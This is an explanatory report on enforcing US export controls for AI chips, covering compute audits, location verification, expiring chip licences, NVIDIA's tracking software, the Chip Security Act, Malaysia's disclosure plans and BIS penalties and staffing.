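Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the customer achieves, and active time is measured in seconds. The provider takes the number of chips and the hours from its allocation logs. If it cannot measure utilisation, it uses a standard assumption or estimates it from power consumption. It then adds up the computing used by all the customer's jobs, checks the total against billed chip-hours, and reports it to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, BIS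 could require reports only for large customers in places it considers high-risk.

Suppose BIS limited each customer to 10²⁵ operations per half-year, and a customer rented H100s from three unrelated providers. US law has no such limit, though the figure matches the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Provider | Chips | Utilisation | Active days | Operations |
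|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 40% | 170 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| B | 700 | 35% | 150 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 600 | 45% | 160 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 10.9 × 10²⁴ |

For provider A, the calculation is 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 14.7 million seconds × 700. Every provider honestly reports less than half the limit, yet the customer has exceeded it by 9%. The November 2026 ceiling would not catch this customer either, even if it were Chinese, unless the three sites counted as linked. At 15,832 TPP per chip, 700 H100s come to 11.1 million TPP, under the ceiling of 12 million, while all 2,000 come to 31.7 million.

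The providers therefore have to pool their figures. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one American banks use to share signs of fraud. Each provider could instead report only to BIS, which would add up the figures so that providers didn't learn about each other's customers. Either way, the records need a common identifier. If a customer signs up through three subsidiaries with different names, someone has to find out that they have the same owner before adding their figures together.

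Early warnings might help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal for providers to set alerts at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at a customer's data or code. With alerts set at a quarter of the threshold, all three providers in the example would have raised one.

Small accounting choices also matter. If provider A could not measure utilisation and assumed 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and the customer would pass. A customer could also use 9 × 10²⁴ operations in each half of the year and pass both times. A rolling twelve-month total would close that gap, but reports would still arrive late. A training run that ended in March might not appear in a report until July, months after the customer got the finished weights.

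The November ceiling limits speed rather than total work, so an auditor checking compliance would look for the largest number of chips that restricted-country companies could use at once. The auditor should be able to answer both questions from the same allocation logs.

Providers could start fairly soon because they already keep these records for billing. Ansari rates such record-keeping as deployable today, though it does not cover companies that run their own chips. Software can also tell AI training from other work by patterns in power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

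### Registers, location checks and expiring licences

A central register would record the serial number, owner and location of every controlled chip. BIS could use it to choose chips for return requests and to notice when two companies claimed the same one. Even a partial record can be useful, as when reporters traced the rack in Shanghai through a warranty database. The register would be hard to keep current after chips leave the United States, because resellers would have to report each sale and foreign governments would have to cooperate. Its entries could also be wrong, so someone would still have to check that the chips are where their owners claim.

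Location checks time a chip's reply to a message to work out how far away it could be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message that only that chip can answer, because only that chip holds the right secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

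An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its replies. Making it look nearer is harder, but possible if the system assumes ordinary internet delays and the owner has an unusually fast private line. A thief who extracted the chip's key could make it look nearer still by having a machine near the landmark reply for it. An attacker could also take over the landmark.

The cost is modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research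 group at Georgetown University, while supporters of legislation on the subject use 50 miles. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait.

A location check works only when a chip is running and online, so it cannot track one through a warehouse or a port. It also does not show who is using the chip remotely.

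Registers, inspections and location checks can reveal that a chip is missing, but they don't stop a thief from using it. A chip that needs a licence to run would stop working once the licence expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence. In one design that Ansari reviews, the licence contains an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates, and the owner must get a new licence to continue. Small security blocks spread across the chip would enforce this. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of the transistors in an H100.

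An allowance measured in operations lasts longer if the chip runs more slowly, so it has no fixed expiry date. An allowance that covers 90 days at full speed would last 225 days at 40% speed. A government that wanted a stolen chip to stop quickly would have to issue small allowances and renew them often, which would be a nuisance for honest owners.

Chip designers would also need much more time to produce expiring licences than to add location checks. Developers have already built a rough location check for the H100. Ansari cites estimates that metering inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. H100s and B300s already in use would not gain the new circuits. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin immediately if the owner lets the inspectors in.

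### NVIDIA's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, an earlier, optional version estimated chips' locations from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers.

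The software sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and owners can use it to show BIS what hardware they have and where it is. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software's code is open to inspection and that the software can read data from the servers but not change anything. On Blackwell and newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

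NVIDIA gave no start date and has not disclosed what happens to a neocloud that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 140,000 that smugglers took into China in 2024 by the best-known estimate. A smuggler would presumably remove the software, so NVIDIA will learn most from chips that stop reporting, and it will need to investigate those even when they belong to a good customer.

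Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent the act needed agreed on 3 December to put it in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, and the President had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act had a good chance of becoming law.

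The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, or monitoring of stocks of them. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, and if the department accepted a signed attestation, the act would add little to the end-user promises that buyers already break.

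The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor and former physicist, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not comment on his account. Its own announcement in November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for a method with 20-mile accuracy.

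### Malaysia's disclosure duty

Malaysia has required permits for exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and now plans to collect information from the data centres that hold them. Under the plan Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani described in November 2026, operators would have to report their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The government also wants to know which companies are behind each site, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

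Malaysia's planned requirement for data centres to declare their GPUs is not yet law. The Straits Times reported in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that the Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, and that only chips under US export controls will have to be declared. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by November, of which 55 were operating, so the other 62 could still design their record-keeping around the law.

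Electricity figures can expose an obvious lie about a site's chips. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 10,000 busy chips need about 20 megawatts. If a site reports importing that many but draws only three megawatts, most of them are either idle or elsewhere. Using electricity figures to confirm the number of chips is much less reliable, because a site that draws 20 megawatts could be running older chips, other equipment or more chips at less than full power. Johari did not mention serial numbers or inspections, and without them officials could not tell whether a particular chip had left.

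Malaysian officials also know little about who uses the chips. In late November the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements. He also said that colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other firms' machines, may not know who the final users are. This is a problem because an operator has to know its customers to find out whether it needs a US licence by February.

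### Objections to continued checking

China's government has treated tracking as a security threat. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the country's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 and claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in the company's chips. Any route into a chip could give criminals or spies another way to attack it.

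The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check is not a backdoor, because the owner controls the software and can see what it does. It adds that the bill does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This is a good answer for location checks but not for expiring licences, which are designed to let someone other than the owner stop the chip. An attacker who stole the signing keys could keep smuggled chips running, and a government that refused renewals could shut down a foreign hospital's AI system as well as a smuggler's.

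Privacy is a bigger problem for audits of computing power than for location checks. A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but an audit shows how much a customer computes and when, so a competitor who saw the records could guess that a new model was coming. Auditors could reduce the risk by collecting totals without code or data, and by leaving out small customers. They would still hold valuable information, and a foreign customer would have to trust the US government not to pass it on to an American rival.

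Chipmakers also worry that tracking will reduce their sales, either because customers dislike it or because compliance is expensive. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* mentions possible new costs for NVIDIA. But the running cost of the landmarks is trivial compared with the company's revenue, and going without tracking may hurt sales more, as NVIDIA's reported pause in shipments to Southeast Asia suggests. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that would otherwise face tighter controls. That depends on officials relaxing the controls once the checks exist, and none of the November rules commits them to doing so.

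### What happens to suppliers that break the rules?

Checks have little effect if failing one has no consequences. BIS can fine a company, ban it from receiving American goods, or put it on the Entity List. The amount of a fine matters less than how it compares with the profit from breaking the rules and the chance of being caught.

In April 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS said this was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A company that expects to pay twice its profit if caught would still come out ahead on average if the chance of being caught were below 50%. The settlement also required audits of Seagate's compliance and included a suspended ban on exporting, which BIS could activate if Seagate broke the rules again. A company that depends on American technology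 would probably fear the ban more than the fine.

Penalties on companies can also push their governments to let inspectors in. China had been delaying checks. In October 2022, BIS began giving foreign governments 60 days to allow a requested check. If a government missed the deadline, BIS would put the company due to be checked on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder, and after another 60 days could move it to the Entity List. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because their government had begun to allow visits. The pressure seems to have worked, although it punished companies for their government's delays.

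The most natural penalty for an admitted supplier is to lose its admission, but the best-known recent withdrawal had nothing to do with misconduct. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. Their plants were VEUs, so they could import most American chipmaking equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the plants' VEU status on 31 December, without publicly accusing either company of diverting anything.

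BIS said the decision closed a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, because American chipmakers in China did not have the same privilege. It planned to license equipment for running the existing plants but not for expanding or upgrading them. BIS expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year, twenty times as many as it later expected the Emirates rule to eliminate.

The announcement came four days after South Korea's president met President Trump in Washington, while the two governments were negotiating over trade and Korean investment. It is hard to know how much those talks influenced the decision. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the United States had granted both companies annual licences covering equipment for their Chinese plants in 2026. TSMC, which lost the same status for its plant in Nanjing, also received one.

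The plants kept running, so the companies mainly lost certainty. A chip plant needs a steady supply of spare parts, and its owner plans new equipment years ahead. Under an annual licence, the company has to forecast a year's needs and hope relations between Washington, Seoul and Beijing don't worsen before the next renewal. But annual renewal also gives BIS a regular chance to look at each plant and make changes without abruptly closing it.

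But the threat of withdrawal deters violations only if suppliers that comply can expect to keep their status. If a VEU can lose its status after years of compliance because trade policy has changed, it has less reason to spend money on staying compliant. BIS could distinguish withdrawals for violations from those for policy changes by publishing its reasons and using a separate procedure for each.

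### Who inspects for BIS?

BIS's early oversight of VEUs in China was poor. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the programme in September 2008, about a year after BIS had approved the first Chinese sites, BIS had no agreement with China that specifically allowed it to visit VEUs. Approved companies also no longer went through the licence reviews that might have prompted a check. The auditors recommended suspending the programme in China until BIS had such an agreement. The Commerce Department disagreed, but the US and Chinese governments reached an understanding on visits in January 2009.

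Staffing remains a constraint. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, though the number may have grown since. For several years, one officer in Singapore had covered most of Southeast Asia as well as Australia and New Zealand. With help from other American officials, BIS carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 overseas checks a year in the early 2020s, across all types of controlled goods. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* blames the agency's trouble in stopping smugglers on its "extremely constrained resources".

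The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than double its 2024 budget of about $191 million. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not give BIS all the resources it needs, so they want private auditors to do much of the work. If the data centre chose and paid those auditors, they would have the same conflict of interest as FedRAMP's assessors. To avoid this, BIS could assign auditors at random and collect the fees itself.

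A dozen officers who each visited one data centre a week could make about 600 visits a year. In practice they would make far fewer, because they also have to check what happened to exported machine tools, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.
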